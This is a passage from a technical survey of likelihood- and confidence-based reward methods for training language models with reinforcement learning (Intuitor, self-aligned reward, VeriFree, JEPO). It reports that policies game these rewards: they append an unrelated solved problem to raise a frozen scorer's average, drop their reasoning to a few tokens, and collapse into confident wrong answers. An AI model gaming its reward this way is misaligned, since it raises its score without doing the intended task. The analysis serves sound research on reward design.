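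The experiments also covered only policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and results for the direct bonus and the single-bound variants are reported only for the smallest model. The error margins come from repeated evaluation of the same trained policy, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. A drop from 3.98 to 1.91 is large enough that this doesn't matter, but a difference as small as 4.01 versus 4.04 is not meaningful. CALIF's ceiling also relies on the starting policy answering plain requests well, which is a safer assumption for some models than for others.

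### Self-aligned reward: the answer with and without its question

CALIF deals with repetition by capping the likelihood. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, subtract instead. They compute the perplexity of the policy's response twice, once after the question and once with the question deleted, and reward the relative drop:

$$R_{\text{SA}}=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y)-\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t v_t\Big),\qquad v_t=\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

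The result is also clipped so that it cannot fall below −1. The policy's current weights are used to compute the score, so the measure changes during training. The response includes the reasoning and the final answer. The training reward is 0.2 times $R_{\text{SA}}$, plus 1 if the answer is correct.

Copying is not rewarded here, because a repeated sentence is just as predictable without the question as with it. Its tokens have $v_t$ near zero and lower the average. In a word problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day, the first mentions of "Janet", "duck" and "16" score highly because the question makes them likely, while a second "Janet" scores low.

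This creates the opposite incentive on length. Suppose a response opens with 20 tokens of facts from the question, averaging $v_t=1$, and continues with 80 tokens of calculation averaging 0.1. The complete response has a reward of 0.24, and the opening alone would have 0.63. Text that merely restated the question should score very well. With the correctness reward present, stopping early saves at most 0.08 and risks losing 1. Without it, nothing holds the policy back. Han and colleagues tested the combinations on Qwen3-4B, averaging over five sets of math problems:

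| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.03 | 765 |
| Correctness | 69.07 | 1,031 |
| Mean log-likelihood given the question | 55.46 | 1,229 |
| Self-aligned reward | 20.96 | 84 |
| Correctness and mean log-likelihood | 69.85 | 936 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 71.41 | 894 |

Used alone, the self-aligned reward cut responses to about a ninth of their original length and reduced accuracy by more than half. The mean log-likelihood alone made responses longer, as it had for Yoon and colleagues, but it did no visible damage when combined with correctness. The two studies used different tasks and scorers, so the difference in results could have several causes. One possible cause is that Han and colleagues used the variant of the training algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small term stays small even in a tied group.

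Adding the self-aligned term to the correctness reward shortened responses for all four of the main models. Compared with using correctness alone, average length fell by 13% for Qwen3-4B, 18% for Phi-3.5-mini, 21% for Qwen3-1.7B and 45% for Gemma3-1B. Accuracy rose for every model, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. Han and colleagues summarize their results as 30% shorter and 4% more accurate, but the accuracy figure depends on runs with PPO, an older training algorithm, where two models gained a lot and the other two lost slightly. Gains on mathematics did not always carry over to other tasks. On LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning absent from the training data, Phi-3.5-mini scored 57.4% with the self-aligned term and 67.6% without it.

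The pull toward short answers can also outweigh the correctness reward. For Qwen2-2B-VL, a small model that handles both images and text, adding the self-aligned term cut responses on the MATH benchmark from 321 tokens to 84, and accuracy fell from 25.25% to 21.22%. A plausible cause is that the self-aligned term, unlike the bonuses of Yoon and colleagues, also applies to wrong answers. On the hardest of its training problems, this model was right about 9% of the time even after training. At that rate, eight independent attempts would all fail in nearly half the groups, and only the self-aligned term, which favors stopping early, would distinguish between them. Han and colleagues suggest instead that a reward based on language alone misses errors in interpreting images, but this is less likely because the model was given the same text problems as before, from which they had removed questions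 with geometric plots.

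## Confidence scored by a frozen model, and the solved problem added to each answer

Yoon et al. and Han et al. combined a likelihood reward with a program that checked constraints or answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) uses no such program. Its method, Intuitor, trains on questions without answers and rewards the policy only for how confident a language model is at each step of the policy's response.

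Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition-style math problems, and its accuracy on 500 others rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. A policy rewarded for correct answers reached 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks unlike the training problems, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the policy trained with the correctness reward scored 8.5%. In these runs the policy scored its own answers with its current weights, but when Zhao and colleagues froze the scorer, the policy learned to exploit it.

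### What self-certainty measures

The reward is called self-certainty. At each position in the response, the scorer has a probability for every token in its vocabulary $V$. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also what the KL penalty uses, and the reward is its average over the response:

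$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_S(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The value is zero if the scorer gives every possible next token the same probability, and it rises as the scorer gives more tokens a probability near zero. Earlier work had used it to pick the best of several finished answers.

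Unlike log-likelihood, self-certainty at a given position does not depend on which token the policy wrote there. Suppose the scorer gives one token a probability of 0.97, and the policy writes a different one with a probability of 0.01. The log-likelihood at that position is −4.6 instead of −0.03, but self-certainty is the same. The unlikely token affects self-certainty only at later positions, where it is part of the context.

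Self-certainty also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly reflects how little probability the scorer gives to tokens that nobody would write. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001 give a higher value, 3.57, even though two tokens are now equally likely. Entropy weights each token by its own probability. It is 0.17 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, and since lower entropy means more certainty, it ranks the first case as more certain. Negative entropy is therefore a different reward from self-certainty. It is closely related to likelihood, because when the policy is its own scorer, the expected log-probability of the next token it samples equals the negative entropy at that position.

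### The extra problem

Zhao and colleagues trained two policies, one scored by the frozen base model and the other by a model with the policy's current weights. Each update used 224 responses, a quarter of the usual number. Around update 100, the policy with the frozen scorer began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses suddenly became much longer, and validation accuracy collapsed. The policy with the updated scorer trained stably throughout.

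The frozen scorer had failed by update 100, when the first policy had written about 22,400 responses, fewer than half as many as in one of the standard Intuitor runs.

It isn't clear how much of the drop in accuracy came from worse mathematics. The smaller models were prompted to put the final answer in a box, and a grader that reads the last box in a response would take the answer to the added problem instead of the original one. The 3-billion-parameter model was also instructed to stop immediately after the box, which suggests that responses continuing past the answer were already a known problem.

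### Why unrelated text raises the average

Self-certainty is a mean over tokens, so adding text with a higher mean than the rest of the answer raises the score, even if that text is unrelated to the question. A policy can't change how hard the original question is, but it can add an easy problem with a routine solution.

The numbers in this example are invented. An answer has 150 routine tokens with a self-certainty of 24 and 50 tokens at difficult steps with a self-certainty of 12. The extra problem has 200 tokens with a self-certainty of 25.

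| Response | Tokens | Mean self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 200 | 21.0 |
| Answer and one solved problem | 400 | 23.0 |
| Answer and two solved problems | 600 | 23.7 |
| Answer alone, with the difficult steps raised from 12 to 20 | 200 | 23.0 |
| Answer with the difficult steps left out | 150 | 24.0 |

The extra problem doesn't change the scorer's confidence on the 50 difficult tokens, but it makes them a smaller share of the average. This increases the reward as much as raising the confidence on every one of those tokens from 12 to 20, which is the kind of improvement the reward was meant to encourage. Intuitor also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify a small lead.

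A policy that repeats text to inflate its likelihood exploits an average in the same way. But the solved problem added to each answer is coherent and new, so a check for repeated phrases would miss it.

Later experiments fit this explanation. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the policy itself to score the self-certainty of each token, sorted each response's tokens by that score, and rewarded the mean score of one band. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced rapid early gains, then a substantial decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gains, and validation accuracy ended at about 60%. Padding does little to raise the second reward. In the example, the least certain tenth averages 12 with or without one extra problem.

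### Failures with an updated scorer

Zhao and colleagues conclude that an updated scorer prevents the exploit because it changes along with the policy. They don't spell out the mechanism, but the arithmetic suggests one. A frozen scorer's confidence on difficult steps stays as low as it was at the start, so easy extra text keeps scoring above the answer. If the policy is its own scorer, training also raises the scorer's confidence in the answers the policy usually gives. Once an answer averages 25 by itself, adding a problem that scores 25 doesn't raise the average.

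When the policy scores its own answers, the reward can rise without any change in the text because the policy's probabilities have become more extreme. As a compromise between this and a frozen scorer, some later methods keep a separate scorer and periodically synchronize it with the policy.

Updating the scorer did not always prevent the exploit either. When Zhao and colleagues applied the original training settings to the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it solved the given problem and then an unrelated one. It did this even before the first update, and more so as training progressed. They got Intuitor to train smoothly on this model by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. The exploit did not have to arise by chance during training because the model already behaved this way, and that may matter as much as whether the scorer is frozen.

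Their other experiments with confidence rewards mostly ended badly, although the policy's current weights supplied the score in all of them:

| Reward | Policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | after a few updates, the same character in reply to every prompt |
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | a peak similar to Intuitor's, then steady decline and longer responses |
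| Summed log-likelihood | Qwen2.5-3B | length and accuracy fell rapidly |
| Mean log-likelihood | Qwen2.5-1.5B | overlong responses and falling accuracy |

The smaller model was a hard test because it often repeated itself even before training. But Intuitor trained it without a collapse, so the choice of confidence measure mattered for this model.

The way the reward entered training also mattered. Intuitor treats self-certainty as a fixed number and uses it to determine which sampled responses become more common. Zhao and colleagues also tried using negative self-certainty directly as the loss, so that each update changed the policy's probabilities in whatever way raised self-certainty fastest. Accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. Direct optimization can raise self-certainty by sharpening the probabilities themselves, without finding an exploit in the text.

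### Longer runs and reasoning models

The standard Intuitor runs on small models lasted only 58 updates, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved steadily throughout its run. Lu and colleagues trained the same model with the same reward on the same collection of math problems, and its validation accuracy eventually fell to zero. Qwen3-1.7B's validation accuracy also fell, from 73.43% at update 30 to zero at update 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54. Longer training is the obvious explanation for the difference from the Intuitor runs, although other settings may also have differed.

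In one of the final responses from Lu and colleagues' runs, the policy had to work with the divisors of 284. It computed 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors, leaving out 142 every time. This response had a self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the response from the best checkpoint.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, found the failure in programming tasks in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which normally writes thousands of tokens before answering, on 6,753 programming problems. They compared self-certainty with negative entropy, mean log-likelihood and the gap between the two most probable tokens. The policy scored its own outputs in every case, with no KL penalty.

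All four rewards shortened the responses, from about 7,300 tokens at update 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at update 100. A policy rewarded for passing tests still wrote about 5,300 tokens. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent, and repetition increased. On LiveCodeBench, the self-certainty policy fell to 9.3% by update 200, while the policy rewarded for passing tests reached 15.4% at update 100.

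The frozen scorer made responses longer, while the updated scorer made them shorter. Averaging confidence over tokens can explain both results. In the invented example, leaving out the 50 difficult tokens raises the mean from 21 to 24, more than adding a solved problem does. A model whose long reasoning contains many uncertain tokens can probably raise its average more easily by leaving them out.

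Jin and colleagues also checked whether confidence still distinguished right from wrong programs. Zhao and colleagues had reported that it did so better after Intuitor training than after training on correct answers, and had taken this as a sign that the policy wasn't exploiting the reward. Jin and colleagues found the opposite. After 105 updates, confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than they did for the policy trained on test results.

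The damage was harder to undo after longer self-certainty training. When Jin and colleagues switched to the test-based reward after 50 updates of self-certainty training, 40 further updates brought the policy to 15.1%, about as good as training on tests from the start. When they switched after 105 updates, the same number of further updates brought it to only 12.0%. By then its samples varied so little that the new reward had few differences to reinforce.

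### When confidence rewards fail

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a general account of these collapses. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They argue that rewards that come from the policy's own confidence contain no information about the right answer, so training can only strengthen the policy's existing preferences.

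They prove this for majority voting, where the policy answers the same question several times and earns a reward of 1 for each response that agrees with the most common answer. Let $p$ be the current probability of that answer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ relative to the current policy, the optimum after one round is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Each such update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way, but as long as the most common answer stays the same and every update makes some progress, its probability converges to 1. This improves accuracy if that answer is right, but otherwise the policy becomes certain of a wrong answer.

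He et al. sketch an extension of their theory to rewards that rise with the probability of the text. They leave out self-certainty, the reward used in Intuitor, because improbable text can also have high self-certainty.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 math problems, with mean log-likelihood under the policy itself as the reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases. In the other 22, it made the model more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong.

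On a larger set of about 17,000 problems, the failures depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of token probabilities led to very short answers, while rewarding negative entropy or mean log-likelihood led to padding with repeated text. Policies trained with self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. According to He and colleagues, self-certainty was stable but brought limited improvement. Jin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both observed collapses, so this stability doesn't carry over to every model and setup.

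Changing the training settings mostly changed when training collapsed. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem, and nearly all settings eventually failed. Even with the most stable ones, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 updates. A KL penalty of strength 0.005 made little difference to majority voting.

The starting model mattered more. With majority voting, He and colleagues counted the updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards still agreed with the correct ones. This took 34 updates for OLMo-2-7B and 383 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Across seven models, those that gained more from ordinary training on correct answers tended to collapse later. On a competition-level test, those gains were 0.4 percentage points for the OLMo model and 17.1 for the Qwen model. This supports the view that confidence rewards work as long as a model's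 confidence is a good guide to correctness.

Very small training sets were an exception. Majority voting remained stable for 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Even when the 32 problems were chosen so that the most common answer to nearly all of them was wrong, training produced small gains on other tests. He and colleagues suggest that the policy memorizes answers to a handful of questions without changing much elsewhere, which is consistent with its smaller drift from the starting model. Confidence rewards may be reasonably safe for adapting a model to a few dozen questions, but not for general training.

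Another option is to stop training before the collapse, since the early gains are real. But choosing when to stop usually requires a validation set with known answers, and the method was meant to work without them.

### Rescaling and voting

*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses certainty only as a small addition to a reward for correct answers. The policy again scores its own certainty. The method rewards certainty on problems that the policy usually solves and penalizes it on problems where more than 40% of attempts fail, to encourage the policy to try something new. The paper cites the earlier work on self-certainty, but its formula uses the mean log-likelihood of the written tokens instead. As printed, the formula also has a minus sign that would give improbable text the highest certainty, contrary to the paper's explanation.

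In early experiments, Li and colleagues saw the policy exploit this term. To keep it from earning more and more by producing extreme log-probabilities, they rescaled the certainty values within each group of 16 responses. They first subtracted the group's mean and divided by its standard deviation, then stretched the results to run from 0 to 1. The first step has no effect on the outcome, because the stretching undoes any earlier shift or change of scale. The result is simply

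$$\tilde C_i=\frac{C_i-\min_j C_j}{\max_j C_j-\min_j C_j}$$

The most certain response in a group gets 1 and the least certain gets 0, however far apart they are. With a coefficient of 0.05, certainty can therefore change the reward by at most 0.05. The most certain response gains nothing from a wider lead, but it is still rewarded for having one. If 15 answers score 21 and one with an added problem scores 23, the answer with the added problem gets 1 and the others get 0. The result would be the same if it scored 21.1.

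Li and colleagues report no run without the rescaling, so its effect is unknown. Much of the method's accuracy probably came from the correctness reward. When they changed the method to reward certainty on every problem, responses were shorter than in any other setting, but average accuracy on four math tests was still 45.4%, compared with 46.9% for the default.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that bounding the reward does not prevent accuracy from collapsing when certainty is the only signal. They gave a reward of 1 to the two responses in each group with the highest mean self-certainty and 0 to the rest. Validation accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 75.89%, above Intuitor's 73.43%, but fell to 6.14% by the end of training.

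Their correction compares responses on more than mean self-certainty. It sorts each response's tokens from most to least certain, divides them into ten windows, and averages the self-certainty in each. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others. The method excludes responses too short to fill the windows, which removes the easiest way to get a high average by being brief. In one comparison, accuracy with this method fell from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7% at the end of training, while Intuitor's fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

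The vote offers less protection against a solved problem added to the answer. Extra tokens that are more certain than the rest of the answer push the whole ranking upward, so a padded response could win most of the windows. Lu and colleagues did not test the method with a frozen scorer, the setting where that exploit first appeared.

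## Rewarding the probability of a reference answer, and reasoning that shrinks to almost nothing

Confidence rewards add no information about which answer is right, but many training sets contain the right answer, and a policy can learn from it without a program that checks answers. The policy writes a chain of thought, and its reward is the probability it then gives to the dataset's answer. This reward can also be used for proofs and other long answers that a program can't easily check. The method does about as well as an ordinary correctness reward when answers are short, but in one large comparison, policies trained on long answers almost stopped reasoning.

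In all of these methods the scorer is the policy itself, with its current weights.

### From a right-or-wrong check to a probability

The version closest to ordinary training is VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. Its reward is the plain probability of the reference answer $a$ after the reasoning $y$, which on average equals the reward from an exact-match check:

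$$R=\pi(a\mid x,y)$$

The training program cuts off the response where the answer would begin, inserts the reference answer and computes its probability in one pass. If the reference answer has a 30% chance after a given chain of thought, the reward is always 0.3, rather than 1 in three out of ten attempts on average and 0 in the rest. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness cannot increase the variance of the updates.

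Qwen3 base models were trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. It reached 65.9% when a separate model judged the answers during training. The average response grew from 613 to 776 tokens, so the reasoning did not shrink.

### Log-probability and JEPO

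To handle long answers as well, other methods take the logarithm, either as a sum or as a mean per token:

$$R=\log\pi(a\mid x,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=\frac{1}{|a|}\log\pi(a\mid x,y)$$

The division has little effect here. Every output for a prompt has the same reference answer, so dividing only changes how much each prompt counts.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, proposed a reward for a whole group of $G$ chains of thought:

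$$R(y_1,\dots,y_G)=\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\pi(a\mid x,y_j)$$

They call the method JEPO, for Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization. It aims to raise the policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms underestimates the logarithm of the average. JEPO averages the probabilities within a group before taking the logarithm, which makes the underestimate smaller, and larger groups shrink it further. Each chain of thought then gets credit for how much it changes the group's result:

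$$A_i=\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}\pi(a\mid x,y_j)-\log\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi(a\mid x,y_j)$$

Suppose three chains of thought give the answer a probability of 0.4 and a fourth gives it one in a million. Under the log-probability reward, the fourth scores 12.9 below the average of the others. JEPO's penalty is only 0.29, because the fourth chain lowers the group's average probability only from 0.4 to 0.3. The log-probability of a long proof can differ by many units from one chain of thought to another, so the best chain largely determines the average and is the only one to gain much credit.

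### The supervised term

Since the policy is also the scorer, training can raise the reward in two ways. The expected reward is a sum over chains of thought of $\pi(y\mid x)\,R(y)$, and both factors depend on the policy's weights. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_y[R]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)+\nabla R\big]$$

The first term makes high-reward reasoning more common. With the log-probability reward, the second term is $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,y)$, which is exactly the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the reasoning as part of the prompt. VeriFree multiplies this term by $\pi(a\mid x,y)$, so it has little effect when the reasoning makes the reference answer improbable.

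Zhou and colleagues think this difference matters because the log-probability reward could teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the reward still trains the policy to write "6" after that reasoning. They suggest this as one reason log-probability methods had trailed correctness rewards in earlier experiments.

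Tang and colleagues tuned the weight of the supervised term directly. For short math answers, values between 0 and 0.01 worked best, and they suspect that larger values made the policy memorize answers regardless of its reasoning. For proofs, they needed a weight of about 1.

### Short answers: equal accuracy, flatter predictions

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared these rewards on two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They used two datasets with short math answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They also used two with mostly long answers, about 50,000 proofs from NuminaMath and about 50,000 everyday requests with responses from Alpaca. The baseline on all four datasets was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answer alone, without any reasoning. The two short-answer datasets had a second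 baseline, reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the reference answer exactly.

The table shows the percentage of short answers that were correct. In greedy decoding, the policy always picks the most probable next token, while in sampling it draws each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities.

| Policy and dataset | Greedy: exact match | Greedy: log-probability | Greedy: probability | Sampled: exact match | Sampled: log-probability | Sampled: probability |
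|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 34.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 36.8 |

With greedy decoding and groups of 32 outputs, the log-probability reward matched or beat the exact-match reward. With groups of 4, it trailed by about 1.5 points on MATH for both models, but repeated runs differed by more than that. JEPO, tested only with groups of 4, showed no clear advantage over the plain log-probability reward.

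With sampling, the log-probability reward falls 7 to 13 points behind exact match because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time. The log-probability reward is highest when the policy gives that answer a probability of exactly 0.7, while the plain probability reward is highest at a probability of 1. Greedy decoding produces the same answer either way. But sampling from the policy that gives it a probability of 0.7 produces that answer only 70% of the time, so the result is right only about half the time if the other 30% is spread over many answers.

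Kwiatkowski and colleagues think sampling also explains why log-probability rewards looked weak in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, who evaluated their policies by sampling. The greedy results support this explanation over the idea that the supervised term taught policies to disregard their reasoning, which should have lowered greedy accuracy too.

The log-probability reward also made the reference answers much more predictable. For Llama on MATH, their perplexity was 2.21 with reasoning, compared with 2.63 for SFT without reasoning and 13.87 after exact-match training. Here the chain of thought helped the policy predict the answer.

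During training, the reasoning first got shorter and then recovered. On MATH, the average chain of thought went from 327 tokens before training to 299 after it for Llama, and from 222 to 381 for Qwen. The dip did not occur with the plain probability or exact-match rewards.

### Later variants for short answers

The supervised term is optional. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) computes the log-probability of the reference answer under the current policy but treats it as a fixed number, which removes the supervised term. The paper trains Qwen2.5 models on about 21,000 math and general questions. Training with this reward gave an average score of 31.49% on seven math and science tests, compared with 31.48% for a right-or-wrong reward. On four general tests, the scores were 36.37% and 34.56%. These results fit the finding that short answers need little or no weight on the supervised term.

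GeneralThinker itself adds credit for individual tokens. For each token of the reasoning it computes

$$\delta_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,a,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The first term is the token's log-probability when the prompt contains the right answer. The second comes from a frozen copy of the starting policy, without the answer in its prompt. Tokens that fit the answer unusually well get a little more credit, and the others get less. Piao and Park standardize these values within each response, clip the extremes and limit their effect to a tenth of the response's advantage, so a token can never be penalized in a response that did well overall. The averages rose to 33.97% and 37.04%. Without the clipping and the limit, training became unstable and the score on general tests fell to 34.31%, below that of the likelihood reward alone. Piao and Park acknowledge that a token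 can fit the answer because of its wording or format without contributing to the solution.

Reasoning can also grow too long for the reward to be informative. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* that as chains of thought get longer, the reference answer's probability becomes similar whether the reasoning ends in a right or a wrong answer. The rewards within a group also move closer together, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges differences that may mean little. Their remedy includes a length penalty for groups in which even the shortest chain of thought is unusually long and the rewards barely differ. The penalty and a filter that drops many of the questions the policy is most uncertain about together raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven benchmarks from 56.2% to 58.0%, although its score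 on one difficult science test fell by 2.7 points. Applying the penalty from the start instead of after 160 updates lowered accuracy on three benchmarks by 5 to 9 points.

### Long answers: nine tokens of reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well each policy predicted held-out reference answers for the proofs and the Alpaca requests.

| | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
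|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before training | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Perplexity, SFT | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Perplexity, log-probability reward | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Perplexity, probability reward | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Reasoning tokens before training | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Reasoning tokens, log-probability reward | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| Reasoning tokens, probability reward | 470 | 225 | 59 | 17 |

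With the log-probability reward, Llama's reasoning on proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9 and never recovered. These counts include 5 tokens of formatting, so only about 4 tokens of reasoning were left. The policy then predicted the proofs exactly as well as SFT did, which is expected because without reasoning only the supervised term still provided a training signal. JEPO left 14 to 34 tokens. Rewarding the average probability per token left 9 to 15 tokens, and a method called RLPR uses this reward with corrections.

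With the plain probability reward, the reasoning on proofs did not shrink, but only because the policy learned nothing. The probability of a whole proof is so tiny that the rewards barely differed. Dividing by the standard deviation might have enlarged the differences, but the training algorithm did not do this. The supervised term is also multiplied by the same tiny probability. On Alpaca, where some answers are presumably short enough for the reward to have an effect, the reasoning did shrink, and Llama's predictions got worse.

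### Why the reasoning shrank

Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked whether short reasoning already had an advantage before training. They had the starting Llama model write 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 proof problems and correlated their length with the log-probability of the reference answer. The correlation was close to zero and slightly positive across all the proofs together, but clearly negative on average within a single problem. Training compares outputs for the same prompt, so the within-problem correlation is the relevant one, and it favored short reasoning from the first update. On MATH, this correlation was also negative for log-probability, and reasoning length dipped when that was the reward. It was slightly positive for plain probability, and length did not dip with that reward.

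The starting model also predicted a reference proof better directly after the question than after its own reasoning, so deleting the reasoning immediately raised the reward. On MATH, the policy could raise the reward further by learning to use its reasoning, because a short answer is hard to predict without working out the problem. No such gain appeared on the proofs.

To test whether the reasoning collapsed because the model was unused to seeing reasoning before a proof, they gave it a warm start. They saved chains of thought from the original model and fine-tuned it to predict the reference answers after them, without training it on the reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning from this starting point still shortened the reasoning, but the length leveled off at 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity was again close to SFT's and did not beat it with the same amount of computation. So unfamiliarity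 explains part of the collapse, but the warm start did not make the reasoning useful.

They also tried to keep the reasoning long by force. One method was a stronger KL penalty. The other added a term to the reward,

$$R_{\text{length}}=r\cdot\min(|y|-l_0,\,0)$$

which subtracts $r$ for every token below a threshold $l_0$ of 100 to 500 tokens. They chose $r$ to roughly cancel the reward that the policy had gained per deleted token early in training. Both methods preserved the reasoning, and both made the reference answers less probable. The stronger the intervention, the greater the loss.

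They offer two further explanations without testing them. Reinforcement learning may need longer to improve long chains of thought, because it's harder to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. If so, forcing the policy to keep its reasoning should have helped, and the dip on MATH should not have depended on the logarithm. Or a long answer, unlike a five-token one, may give the model enough room to reason internally while it processes the text.

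A simpler explanation, which follows from how the score is computed, is that the proof already contains its own reasoning. The scorer predicts each token from all the reference tokens before it, so by the middle of a proof its context includes the definitions, the strategy and half the argument. A chain of thought can help only where the next step is still hard to predict. It can also lower the score. If the policy plans a proof by induction and the reference proof is by contradiction, even a sound plan makes the reference less probable.

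### JEPO's longer runs

Tang and colleagues got a better result when they trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. At both sizes, the models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than those trained with SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since Tang and colleagues' runs were about ten times as long as their own. Tang and colleagues also used 64 or 128 prompts per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower.

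This shows that the collapse to SFT's level is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning itself helped. Tang and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of passes through the data, and JEPO used considerably more computation because it generates and processes four chains of thought per proof on each pass. JEPO also needed the supervised term. When they removed it from the 70-billion-parameter run, the likelihood of unseen proofs plateaued at a worse level. Training a model to predict the same proof after many different chains of thought might reduce overfitting even if the chains were uninformative. A run with chains of thought taken from unrelated problems would test this. Tang and colleagues describe the reasoning before proofs as mostly high-level outlines but don't report how its length changed.

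### An exploit or a correct finding

Dropping the reasoning was an exploit if the goal was to train reasoning, because the policy raised its reward without doing any. It was the right response if the goal was to predict the reference proofs. The target text was fixed, so the policy could not make it more predictable by rewriting it, and the improvement carried over to unseen proofs. Policies that had to keep reasoning did worse.

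Reasoning can also shrink without a likelihood reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a policy trained with ordinary outcome rewards to label text according to subjective criteria. After about 70 updates, its reasoning shrank toward zero, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. Requiring frontier models to reason also lowered their performance on most of these tasks, so short reasoning may be the better strategy in such cases.

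But a policy that predicts a reference proof well can't necessarily prove the theorem. In the math experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, exact-match training raised Qwen's greedy accuracy on DeepScaleR from 14.0% to 38.3%, but it also raised the perplexity of the reference answers from 13.1 to 34.9. Judged by perplexity alone, the model would seem to have gotten worse. Neither Kwiatkowski and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues graded proofs written by their policies, so a policy that reasons first might still write better ones.

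Some evidence that a collapse can be a mistake comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*. They trained three base models on 200,000 general questions with answers, and compared several likelihood rewards by how well the policies then answered other questions. Their most successful reward for the two Llama models gives more weight to the answer tokens that are hard to predict without reasoning:

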